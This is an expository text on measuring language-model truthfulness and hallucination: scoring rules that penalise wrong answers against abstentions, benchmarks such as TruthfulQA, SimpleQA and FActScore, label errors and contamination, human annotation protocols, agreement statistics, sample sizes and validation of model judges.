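Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be honest, but they measured its truthfulness because they saw no way to infer the beliefs of such an opaque system and compare them with what it wrote. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and measured how often the model made up information in tasks such as summarization, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. The second measure tests faithfulness to the prompt, so a model could improve on it without being right about the world more often.

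### Scoring a model that can decline

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 50 wrong, while Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong and declines to answer 40. A has the higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, at 50% to B's 45%. But B is right on 75% of the questions it attempts, compared with 50% for A, and a user who trusted every answer would accept 15 wrong answers from B and 50 from A.

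One way to count those errors is to subtract a penalty $p$ for each wrong answer and give nothing for declining:

$$\text{score} = \text{right} - p \times \text{wrong}$$

A then scores $50 - 50p$ and B scores $45 - 15p$. B is ahead when $35p > 5$, so any penalty above 1/7 of a point reverses the ranking.

The penalty also determines when a guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses $p$ points, a model with probability $q$ of being right gains an average of $q - p(1-q)$ points by answering, which is above zero only if $q > p/(1+p)$. For a penalty of 1/7, this break-even confidence is 12.5%. If A and B do equally well on the 60 questions that B attempts, A must have got 5 of the other 40 right, or 12.5%. B was therefore right to decline those 40 questions if the penalty is higher than 1/7.

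| Penalty per wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Model A | Model B | A model that declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 1/7 | 12.5% | 42.9 | 42.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | −150 | −15 | 0 |

Researchers have chosen very different penalties. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which is a penalty of 1. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4 because a company's assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. At that penalty, a model that never answered would score higher than both A and B. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, and a wrong drug dose does much more harm than a wrong football score.

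Two real models have results similar to those of the invented ones. The OpenAI blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. The older model has higher accuracy, but the newer one scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.04 points.

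SimpleQA's own summary score, called F1, is a compromise. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If $c$ is the share of all questions that the model gets right and $a$ the share that it attempts, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

Model A has an F1 score of 50% and model B 56%. But F1 still rewards some guessing, because attempting one more question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. This threshold is lower for weaker models. A model that scores 56% gains from guesses with a chance above 28%, while a model that scores 20% gains from any guess with a chance above 10%.

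It is safer to report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers and let readers apply their own penalty. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) similarly doesn't treat a lower answer rate as a failure unless the error rate is reported beside it.

Even these shares don't separate a model's knowledge from its tendency to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) therefore tests models on short questions twice, once allowing them to decline and once requiring an answer. If an SFT model and its RLHF successor get the same number right when required to answer, but the RLHF model declines less often when allowed to, then RLHF has made the model more likely to answer but probably hasn't changed its knowledge.

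### The argument that accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods because pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and most benchmarks then reward guessing. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

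The first half of the argument concerns base models. It compares producing a correct answer with the apparently easier task of recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training text and half are randomly chosen wrong ones. The base model takes the test through its own probabilities, and a response counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Let $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ be the share of items that it misjudges and $\text{err}$ the share of its own responses that are wrong. If every question has $|V|$ valid responses and $|E|$ wrong ones, then

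$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The threshold is $1/|E|$, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term is about half a percentage point. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the items must therefore give wrong answers at least 19% of the time.

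Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get about 20% or more wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many things appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all.

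The bound assumes good calibration, which pretraining encourages. It doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that correctly answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong, though it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

The second half of the argument explains why post-training does not produce something closer to that cautious program. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, answering is the better choice whenever there is any chance of being right, so developers who tune models for such scores will end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model judge that can give partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward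 for declining in four other leading benchmarks either.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. (For 75%, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want established benchmarks to adopt the rule because a few specialist hallucination tests would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

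How much guessing raises a benchmark score depends heavily on the type of question. Blind guesses on 100 four-option questions score about 25 points on average, but a blind guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of being right. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini attempted 51 more questions in every hundred than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got only two more right. Because these are different models, the comparison is only a rough guide to the value of guessing. It suggests that the incentive to guess is weak on obscure open questions, although two points can still decide a model's place on a leaderboard.

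The link from benchmarks to training is also indirect. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and Naboulsi points out that Kalai and colleagues ran no experiment that separates a model's lack of knowledge from its incentive to answer.

*TruthRL* comes closer to testing the incentive by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with two rewards. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one gave −1 for declining and the other gave 0. Averaged over four sets of questions, with no documents to consult, the model penalized for declining got 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong and never declined. The other model got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong and declined the rest. Accuracy alone would rank the penalized model higher, although it made about three times as many errors.

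That is good evidence that models learn to guess when the reward treats declining to answer as failure, but not that leaderboards led developers to use such rewards. The argument also applies less well to RLHF than to verifiable rewards, because RLHF's reward model predicts human preferences, and OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to favour answers that admitted uncertainty.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that new scoring rules can't help a model that cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, the model would learn only to express doubt in contexts that resemble its training examples.

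The strong version of this objection conflicts with experimental results. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that did not penalize expressions of uncertainty. The model then declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Declining at random would have left its accuracy about the same. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which a model's internal activations helped predict whether its answers were right. Even if a model's doubt is only a learned pattern, it is useful if it appears mostly where the model would have been wrong. But the trained model still got three in five of its attempts wrong, so it often failed to recognize what it didn't know.

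Evaluators must also choose whether to tell the model the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold stated because there is otherwise no agreed point at which a model should answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* leaves it out because it measures how products behave as shipped. Few users state a threshold, so a hidden rule better reflects everyday use. Stating the rule tests whether the model can adjust its caution when asked, which matters to developers of products such as medical tools.

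### TruthfulQA and its two formats

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. One example is "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" In the written format, the model answers in its own words, and a judge decides whether the answer is true and whether it is informative. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from a list. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions with four or five options and one correct answer, because judging written answers takes more labour.

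The two formats can give the same model different results, most obviously when it declines to answer. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative in the written format, and the multiple-choice format has no equivalent option. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed InstructGPT to say this if it was unsure, it tended to be truthful but uninformative.

Suppose a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions truthfully and informatively, declines 50 and gets 20 wrong. Because declining counts as truthful, it scores 80% on truthfulness, but only 30% of its answers are both truthful and informative. If it has to choose from listed options instead, and guesses blindly on the 50 questions it had declined, it gets about 41% right. A bolder model that writes 55 true and informative answers and 45 false ones, and whose multiple-choice picks match its written answers, scores 55% on all three measures.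 The cautious model therefore ranks higher on truthfulness but lower on the other two measures.

Recognizing an answer is also a different task from producing one. A model might never bring up the misconception that watermelon seeds are poisonous but choose it when it appears as an option, or it might write the misconception in reply to an open-ended question but reject it when the correct answer is listed next to it. Multiple choice requires the model to respond in a form the scoring program can read, and Lyu's results showed how much this requirement can lower a base model's score.

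Published results on RLHF and factual accuracy differ. Ouyang and colleagues reported more truthful written answers after RLHF, while Li and colleagues reported lower multiple-choice accuracy. But the two studies used different models and preference data, so the answer format may explain little of the difference. Scoring the same checkpoints in both formats would show how much the format matters.

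TruthfulQA is a poor measure of accuracy on obscure facts, because a model could avoid every popular myth and still invent dates of birth. The benchmark's designers also selected some of the questions because GPT-3 had failed them, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage in any comparison. On the other questions, InstructGPT's lead was a couple of percentage points smaller. By 2025, Haas and colleagues considered the benchmark saturated, meaning that modern models score too well for it to distinguish the best ones. It may still separate smaller models or early checkpoints.

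### Short questions about obscure facts

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 with 4,326 short questions, mostly about little-known facts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a prompted ChatGPT model compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Haas and colleagues at Google found that many of the questions in SimpleQA were near-duplicates, including 119 that asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model trained on a source that lists these dates can improve on all of them at once, so they provide much less evidence than 119 independent questions. Almost a third of SimpleQA's questions asked for a date. The researchers removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, balanced the topics and types of answer, and checked conflicting sources. The resulting set, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions.

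Correcting the reference answers changed the scores. The F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as the researchers removed ambiguous or disputed questions and replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. It fell to 55.6% when they dropped questions that three leading models had all answered correctly.

That last step helps the benchmark rank strong models but makes it a worse guide to everyday accuracy. At several earlier stages, the researchers had also favoured questions that those three models got wrong. A score of 55% therefore does not mean a user will get a wrong answer nearly half the time.

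The smaller set also has a wider margin of error. For a model that gets half of 1,000 questions right, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus three percentage points. For the original 4,326 questions, it would have been about plus or minus one and a half points if those had all been independent. A small gain from RLHF could easily fall within the three-point margin.

The automatic grader also makes errors. Haas and colleagues graded each answer ten times and read the cases in which the grades varied most. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, but one model's answer was three a minute, or 180 an hour. For a question about how many years a television character had worked in his department, another model's answer was that the programme gives no exact number but makes clear it was a very long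 time. This could be graded as either a wrong answer or a refusal. Haas and colleagues revised the grader's instructions, but such cases are a particular problem for comparisons between training stages. If RLHF makes a model hedge more, the grader will be less reliable for that model than for its SFT predecessor.

Both versions of SimpleQA test how well a model recalls single facts without searching. OpenAI's blog post mentions models scoring close to 100% on SimpleQA. Those models could probably search, since the best score Haas and colleagues found without tools in the same month was about 55%. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

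More recent results are available for AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy in April 2026, the highest of any model at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. This account is secondhand, and developers have since released newer models.

The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not get right, so it can exceed 43% even though the model got 57% of all the questions right. GPT-5.5 answered a little under 39% of all the questions wrongly and declined only about 4% or 5%. When it attempted an answer, it was right about 60% of the time.

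The choice of denominator makes a large difference to the hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of all questions, 54% of those it attempted and 33% of those it didn't get right. For o4-mini the figures are 75%, 76% and 99%. The last rate shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but it can be misleading by itself. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and the other one incorrectly would have a rate of 100% on this measure.

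Guesses about obscure facts rarely succeed, so a model that gets 57% right must have learned a great deal, even if it also guesses when it lacks the answer. Live in the Future therefore goes too far in concluding that the top scorers are the models that guess most readily, not those that have learned the most.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of facts, and marking the whole answer right or wrong would hide most of the differences between models. FActScore instead breaks the answer into short claims and checks each one against a source. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in answer $y$, the answer's score is

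$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported}]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over its answers.

Because the score is the share of claims that the source supports, a model can raise it by making fewer claims. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and the source supports 15, so it scores 75%. The model then drops the ten claims it was least sure of, six of which were supported. The shorter biography has nine supported claims out of ten and scores 90%, but the reader has lost six true facts. In general, leaving out a claim should raise the score whenever that claim is less likely to be supported than the answer's average claim.

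FActScore also weights all claims equally. "She was a writer" counts as much as the year she died, so a model can improve its score by adding safe, obvious statements. A gain in FActScore could therefore come from better knowledge, shorter answers or more obvious claims.

Refusals can distort the score even more. *Stick to What You Know* counts a refusal as fully supported when calculating FActScore. The study prompted two versions of Qwen 3 4B, trained on different SFT data, for biographies of 500 people.

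| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| FActScore, with refusals counted as fully supported | 34.1% | 76.4% |

The second version gave about half as many supported facts but scored more than twice as high. Excluding refusals from the average changes the scores to about 34% and 52%, so over half of the 42-point gap came from counting refusals as perfect answers. The researchers attribute the higher score to more conservative answering and report the other figures beside it.

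LongFact, a set of prompts asking for long answers on many topics, comes with a score called F1@K that also rewards quantity. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that are supported and $\min(S/K, 1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the number of supported facts a reader wants. If $K$ is 20, the longer biography scores 75% on both parts and overall, while the shorter one scores 90% and 45%, which gives 60% overall. If $K$ is 5, both biographies have enough facts, and the shorter one scores higher, at 95% to 86%. Researchers therefore have to decide how much detail a good answer should contain, and that choice can determine which model scores higher.

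All these scores depend on the source used for checking. The biography test in *Stick to What You Know* covers only people who have a Wikipedia page and uses only that page as evidence. A true claim missing from the page can't count as supported, so the test measures agreement with Wikipedia and only indirectly measures truth.

WildHallucinations covers a wider range of subjects, including computing, finance and geography. *Stick to What You Know* used 500 of its entries, about half of which have no Wikipedia page, and checked the claims against evidence from Google Search. The wider search can support more true claims, but it can also turn up unreliable pages. The researchers excluded claims that their checking model could not reach a verdict on. This avoids marking true claims wrong just because evidence is hard to find, but it may also leave a model unpenalized for some invented facts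 that are too obscure to check.

### Label errors and contamination

Reference answers are sometimes wrong. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had a faulty answer or some other defect. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an average error rate of 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 57% for its small virology section.

If errors in the reference answers are random, they have little effect on comparisons between models. For example, if 6.5% of the reference answers are wrong and a model gets no credit for answering those questions correctly, a true gain of ten points would appear as about 9.4 points.

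Faulty questions tend to be among those that seem hardest, because a strong model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of factual recall, reviewed the 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question. It removed 43 of them (18%) as low quality, although those 43 made up less than 2% of the whole benchmark. A developer who keeps only the questions that models fail, without checking them by hand, will therefore keep a large share of the bad ones.

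Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*, compare a model's answers with those of several other models instead of with human reference answers, giving more weight to the models that seem expert on the question. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but models trained on similar internet text may share mistakes, and a shared mistake would look like agreement on a fact.

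A separate problem is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions and their answers. The training data is expected to cover the facts being tested, but it should not contain the benchmark's wording of the questions. SimpleQA's questions have been public since 2024, so later training data could well include them. A model that repeats an error in the benchmark's answer key was probably trained on either the benchmark or the faulty source behind the error.

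Private questions give some protection against contamination. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions about subjects that interest users, with answers found in Wikipedia, and keeps half of them private. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen some of those questions. However, each half has only 1,052 questions, so chance alone could produce a gap of around four points for a model that gets about half of them right, and this check would miss mild contamination.

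Leaked test questions distort a comparison of training stages more when they leak into the post-training data than into the pretraining text. The base model and all its successors have seen any questions in the pretraining text, so much of the advantage cancels out when one checkpoint is compared with another. Questions in the SFT examples or RLHF prompts help only the later checkpoints, and the resulting gain looks exactly like an improvement from training. Researchers with access to the post-training data can search it for the test questions. If the developer keeps that data secret, questions written after the model was finished are a safer test.

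## Annotating answers systematically

Benchmarks can only cover questions with known answers. Most real requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining a contract, have no reference answer, so people have to judge each model's response. They can favour a model for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its answers always appearing first. Writing a protocol before anyone reads the answers removes many of these influences and lets other researchers see which ones remain.

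### Preparing the answers

Suppose researchers want to compare a base model, an SFT model and an RLHF model on the requests people send to a company's assistant. They start by defining the population, such as all English requests sent in March, and draw prompts from it at random. The results then apply to that population but may not apply to others. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Such exclusions are reasonable, but they change the population, so researchers should exclude prompts before seeing any answers and report how many they removed.

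Prompts are best split into training and test sets by customer. A customer building a product may send the same instructions hundreds of times with small changes, so splitting by individual prompt would put near-copies in both sets. OpenAI split its prompts by customer, removed prompts that shared a long opening passage, and kept at most 200 from any one customer.

Each model then generates one answer to each prompt, and the researchers keep every answer, because regenerating one model's poor answers would give it an unfair advantage. Base models often answer a question and then continue with a new one, so a program can cut their text at a fixed point, such as the start of the next question, before anyone reads it. If the base model answers each prompt twice, once without examples and once with few-shot examples, and the SFT and RLHF models answer once each, 500 prompts produce 2,000 answers.

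Labelers should see the answers without model names and in a new random order for each prompt. They may still favour the first answer they read, but shuffling spreads that advantage evenly across the models. Lambert's *Preference Data* also warns about prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has too much influence on the choice. Shuffling can't help with this. Even without names, an experienced labeler may recognize a base model by its rambling or an RLHF model by its lists. Researchers can check this by asking labelers to guess which model wrote each answer in a sample. If they guess right much more often than chance, their ratings may partly reflect what they expect from each model.

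### Labeling helpfulness and accuracy separately

An overall rating is a poor way to detect factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in models' answers and another group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Ratings fell most when an answer refused a reasonable request, and much less when it contained a factual error.

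The same person shouldn't both mark errors and rate overall quality, because each judgement affects the other. The workers who marked errors also gave overall ratings, and these followed the errors more closely than the other group's ratings did. Impressions of quality also affected the error labels. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the model had written to a different prompt. Workers correctly rated it below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the truth of its statements didn't depend on the prompt.

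The people who judge helpfulness can rate each answer and then rank all the answers to a prompt. Lambert describes a five-point scale for comparing two answers that includes a tie and an eight-point scale that doesn't. A tie option is probably better for evaluation, because forcing judges to choose between equally good answers adds noise and may lead them to choose based on length or formatting.

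Accuracy annotators go through a list of the claims in each answer, mark each one as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle, and record the source they used. Having to name a source makes it harder to approve a claim just because it sounds right. Refusals get a separate label. A second annotator relabels a random sample, perhaps a fifth, without seeing the first annotator's labels.

Before reading any labels, the researchers write down their main measure, how they will treat ties and refusals, and which models they will compare. Otherwise they could pick whichever comparison turned out well. OpenAI's label sheet for InstructGPT had 12 entries, so comparing three models pairwise on each entry gives 36 comparisons. Even if the models didn't differ at all, about two of those comparisons would be expected to come out significant at the 5% level.

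### InstructGPT's labelers and label sheet

Since the InstructGPT paper in 2022, few developers have described their annotation in as much detail. According to Lambert, no open model available in 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it.

OpenAI screened candidate annotators by having them flag sensitive text, rank answers by quality and write answers to sensitive prompts. It looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Candidates also reported which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The final choice was subjective. None of the tests specifically covered fact-checking.

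Annotators gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it. Three questions concerned whether the answer attempted the right task, met the stated constraints and suited a customer assistant. Seven concerned sensitive content, such as violence, harmful advice or moral judgments. Only the question about hallucination dealt with accuracy, and OpenAI used the responses to it to measure faithfulness to the prompt. A wrong date in an answer to a general question could therefore have affected only the overall rating.

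OpenAI at first also asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because they had to speculate about how somebody might use the text. Labelers can judge what an answer contains more consistently than they can judge its consequences.

To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. This is defensible for estimating an average win rate, because labeling a new prompt usually adds more information than labeling an old one again. However, single labels don't show which prompts people disagree about, and researchers need some repeated labels to measure agreement.

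### Measuring agreement between labelers

The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, which had produced no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. This group did not take the screening test, so screening was evidently unnecessary for that level of agreement.

Some agreement happens by chance. Two people who tossed coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if each labeler had used the labels equally often but at random:

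$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people check the same 200 claims, with these results:

| | Second labeler: supported | Second labeler: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler: supported | 130 | 20 |
| First labeler: unsupported | 20 | 30 |

The two annotators agree on 160 of 200 claims, so $p_o$ is 0.80. Each calls 75% of the claims supported, so by chance both would choose "supported" on $0.75^2$, or 56.25%, of claims and "unsupported" on $0.25^2$, or 6.25%. That makes $p_e$ 0.625 and kappa $0.175/0.375$, or 0.47. Most of the 80% agreement therefore arises because both annotators call most claims supported.

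If they had agreed on 80 supported and 80 unsupported claims, and again split the other 40 evenly, kappa would have been 0.60 with the same 80% agreement. Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues used, corrects for chance differently and gives 0.68 for the claims in the table. Their AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest for any error type, therefore can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.64. Refusals, which are much easier to spot, had an AC1 of 0.94.

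Reporting agreement on errors alone also helps, since the researchers want to count errors. When the first labeler called a claim unsupported, the second agreed in 30 of 50 cases. A third person can settle the 40 disputed claims by checking the sources. Disputes about helpfulness are harder to resolve because people may want different things from an answer.

We can estimate how much labeler disagreement affects InstructGPT's win rates. Suppose that one answer in each pair is truly better and that every labeler independently picks it with probability $a$. Two labelers then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to an $a$ of about 84%. At that accuracy, a model whose answers were truly better in 80% of comparisons would receive only about 70% of the votes. Random mistakes therefore make a real improvement look smaller. If labelers disagree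 because their tastes differ, however, there is no single true win rate to estimate.

### How confident wording hides errors

Labelers can agree closely and still be wrong if the same feature of an answer misleads all of them. To test whether tone misleads labelers, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and also collected answers without those instructions. The models summarized news articles, described products and explained how to do things. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully labeled 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

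| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. These results exclude refusals, which were common among the cautious answers. The researchers suggest that cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims.

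The researchers labeled only about 60 answers for each tone, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points. They also knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. Their ranking of the three tones is therefore uncertain. But at the baseline tone they found almost five times as many answers with factual errors as the crowdworkers did, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

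The crowdworkers probably had too little time to check facts on Wikipedia or Google as instructed. The job paid £0.60 for each pair of answers and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. Paying per claim and requiring a source for each verdict would give workers more reason to look things up.

RLHF may make a model sound more confident, and hurried labelers could then report fewer errors than at an earlier training stage even if the number of errors stayed the same. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary, since the models also differed in other ways.

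### How many answers a comparison needs

Even perfect labels leave uncertainty, because another random sample of prompts would give a different result. Suppose one model makes an error in 17% of 500 answers and another in 21% of 500 answers to different prompts. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{500} + \frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{500}} \approx 0.025$$

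Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.9 percentage points. The difference is 4 ± 4.9 points, so the data are consistent with no difference.

Giving both models the same prompts usually narrows the margin. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between the models on each question and then the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others for both models. In terms of each model's own standard error and the correlation $\rho$ between their scores, the result is

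$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Suppose two models answer the same 500 prompts, one making errors on 85 and the other on 105, with 60 prompts in common. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.55, and the margin of error falls to 3.3 points. The interval for the difference in error rates runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points and no longer includes zero. If the errors were uncorrelated, pairing would not narrow the interval. Successive checkpoints of one model probably fail on many of the same prompts, which makes pairing especially useful for comparing SFT with RLHF.

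Related prompts, by contrast, widen the margin of error. If 100 customers each supplied five of the 500 prompts, the results for one customer's prompts are likely to resemble each other, so the sample contains less information than 500 independent prompts would. With $m$ prompts per customer and a correlation $r$ between the results for any two of them, the squared standard error grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$. A correlation of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.8 and widens the margin from 3.3 to 4.4 points.

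| Design | Margin on a difference of 4 points |
|---|---|
| 500 different prompts for each model | ±4.9 |
| 2,000 different prompts for each model | ±2.4 |
| The same 500 prompts for both models | ±3.3 |
| The same 500 prompts, from 100 customers | ±4.4 |
| The same 2,000 prompts for both models | ±1.6 |

DROP is a reading test with many questions about each passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Claims within one answer are grouped in the same way, so calculating an error rate for each answer and comparing those rates is safer than treating thousands of claims as independent.

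Researchers should choose the sample size before they start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 17% and 21%, they would need about 1,500 answers per model if each model answers different prompts, or about 680 if both answer the same prompts, with the overlap assumed above. With 500 shared prompts, they would miss the difference about a third of the time. Miller's example, with somewhat different assumptions, requires 969 questions to detect a three-point difference.

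Sampling several answers per prompt from each model also reduces noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. When people do the labeling, however, ten answers cost ten times as much as one, and the money is better spent on new prompts. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

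### Validating a model judge

A model judge makes it affordable to grade thousands of answers. But the margins of error are valid only if the labels are correct, and a larger sample doesn't average out the judge's systematic mistakes.

Researchers can test a judge on answers that a program can check for correctness. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model to the same question, shuffled their positions and asked judges to pick the better one, so random guessing would score 50%. With the Arena-Hard benchmark's judging set-up, Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer in 86% of pairs on competition mathematics but only 54% on short programming problems. With AlpacaEval's set-up, the same model scored 63% on the mathematics. Newer judges may well do better, but this variation is a good reason to test a judge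 on the study's intended task with the exact prompt it will use.

For answers that no program can check, people label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample gives two rates: the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $q_1$, and the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, $q_0$. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

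Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. It overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that. If a model's true accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the reported figure rises only from 66% to 72%. More generally, a judge with the same two rates for both models shrinks a true difference by a factor of $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, called Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. Rearranging the formula recovers the true accuracy:

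$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The correction adds uncertainty because $q_0$ and $q_1$ are estimates. Suppose people label 200 of a model's answers and find 160 correct and 40 incorrect. With the judge in the example, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about 7.8 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of further answers. The 200 human labels alone would give 5.5 points, so using this judge would make the estimate less precise. A judge that was right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would reduce the margin to about 3.4 points.

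### When a judge misses more of one model's errors

Comparisons become much less reliable when the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose an SFT model and an RLHF model both get 20% of their claims wrong. The judge never rejects a true claim, but it catches 90% of the SFT model's false claims and only 70% of the RLHF model's, perhaps because the RLHF model words them more convincingly. The measured error rates are then 18% and 14%, even though the models are equally accurate. With 5,000 independent claims from each model, the margin of error on this four-point difference is only 1.4 points, so the difference looks statistically significant.

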